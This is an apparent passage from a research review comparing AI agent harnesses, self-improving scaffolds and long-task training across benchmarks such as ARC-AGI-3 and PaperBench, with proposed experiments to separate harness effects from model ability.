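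The thesis compares five harness configurations in 24-hour runs, all with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Up to about 80% of the benchmark, the harnesses the agent built itself were at least as efficient as the expert one. Giving a new run the harness from an earlier run sped up the early game by as much as 20%. But when the agent could no longer change its harness, it played worse in the harder parts, evidently because tools that suited the early game were not enough later. Because every configuration used the same model, we can't tell from these runs whether a weaker or stronger model would gain as much.

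Seth Karten later tried a self-improving harness on ARC-AGI-3's public games. *Continual Harness* reports a score of 20.54% at a cost of $774. Hermes, another agent that updates its own skills, scored 8.25% at a cost of $5,674 with the same model and the same connection to the games. The two systems differ in more than one part, so this comparison can't show which difference accounts for the gap.

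Wang and colleagues compared two models. They used VISTA, a harness designed for these games, and gave every version a budget of 2,000 actions. In the first row below, each model used its own company's coding agent.

| Harness | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code or Codex | 44.3 | 4.6 |
| VISTA with a fixed harness | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| VISTA, where the agent can update its memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
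| VISTA, where the agent can also write skills and tools | 77.5 | 38.2 |

This is a real case of the interaction in the invented example. Replacing the company's coding agent with fixed VISTA raised Terra's score by 16.5 points and lowered Opus's by 1. Letting the agent change its harness then added 17 points for Terra and 34 for Opus. In relative terms, both models improved by about 80%.

Terra wrote tools for comparing two images of the game, linking game states and marking routes. Its score on one game rose from 11.8 to 100, but some other scores fell. The averages come from the public games, so they don't show how well the rewritten harnesses would work on unfamiliar games.

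Weak models may gain nothing from being able to change their own harness, even though they most need the help. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) summarises two examples. Gemini Flash-Lite stalled below 20% when it tried to improve its own Pokémon harness. GPT-5 Nano's score on software tasks fell by 68% in relative terms when it made its own tools, while Gemini 3 Pro reached 77.4% with the same approach.

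A model that writes poor harnesses might still benefit from one that another model wrote. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) distinguishes the ability to write useful harness updates from the ability to benefit from them. To measure these abilities separately, one could have a weak and a strong model each write a harness, then run both models in both harnesses. If the weak model did well in the strong model's harness but badly in its own, its problem would be writing harnesses. If it did badly in both, it would also have trouble using them.

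### Does scaffolding become unnecessary?

Lance Martin of Anthropic argues that every part of a harness reflects an assumption about what the model can't do, and that these assumptions go out of date. His main example is the context resets that Claude Opus 4.5 no longer needed. He warns that an outdated part can hold a better model back, so developers should regularly ask what they can stop doing. He also describes additions that helped a newer model, such as letting Opus 4.6 start sub-agents, which improved its result on BrowseComp by 2.8% over its best runs without them. Martin mainly wants a harness that leaves more decisions to the model.

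Prithvi Rajasekaran, also at Anthropic, agrees that individual parts go out of date, but believes that the number of useful combinations doesn't shrink and that they move to harder tasks. His evidence is that when he moved from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the evaluator in his coding harness became unnecessary for much of the work but still caught faults in the hardest parts. This evidence covers one model upgrade and a few builds, which he judged himself.

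A third view emphasizes training. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) contrast methods such as context management, which don't change a model's parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), with training that improves its "inherent" ability to do long tasks. They trained a model with 106 billion parameters to reproduce the results of research papers, a job that can take 12 hours and doesn't fit in its context window.

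The researchers first collected thousands of long runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and cut them into overlapping pieces short enough for the model being trained to learn from. Each piece began with the agent reading the paper and then skipped to a later stretch of its work. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards better results, and gradually extended the time limit. On PaperBench, which grades reproductions of research papers, the average score rose from 38.6 to 55.9 after the first stage and to 62.6 after the second. The first stage also raised the average number of turns from 115 to 733, so the improvement came with the model learning, among other things, to keep working longer.

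These gains show that training can do a lot, but they don't rule out large gains from scaffolding. Liu and colleagues also improved the harness, which required the agent to read the paper and stopped it from ending the task too early, a simple way to enforce the persistence that training also produced. They cut the training examples to fit a limited context window, so the model may have learned to work with this particular way of managing context. Better scores on other benchmarks, including software repair, suggest that at least some of the improvement is more general.

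The results so far show no single trend. On SWE-Bench Pro, Codex CLI helped the two smaller versions of GPT-5.4 more than the full-sized model, as Martin's argument predicts. On ARC-AGI-3, being able to change the harness gained the stronger of two models twice as many points as the weaker one. PRO-LONG's log helped three models of different ability by similar amounts. Strong models seem to need less help operating an environment, but they can do more with a full record and the freedom to write programs.

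A direct test of Martin's claim would run each new model on the same old tasks, with and without the same old harness. He would expect the gain from the harness to shrink, and some parts of the harness eventually to lower scores. The gain should be measured both in percentage points and as the share of failures the harness removes, because a model that already scores 95% without it can gain at most five points.

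Rajasekaran could accept that result, because his claim is about new tasks and new harnesses. A fair test would choose tasks that each new model completes about half the time on its own, then give developers the same time and money for each model to build the best harness they can. If the gain from the harness stayed about the same across generations, the useful combinations would be moving, as he claims. If the gain fell steadily, harnesses would have less and less to add.

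To test the third view, one could run the KLong model before and after training, both in its own harness and in a plain loop that handles context differently. If training improved the ability itself, the score should rise in both. If the score rose only in the model's own harness, the model would mainly have learned to use that harness. The four scores would also show whether the harness adds less after training, as expected if the model had learned to do some of what the harness does.
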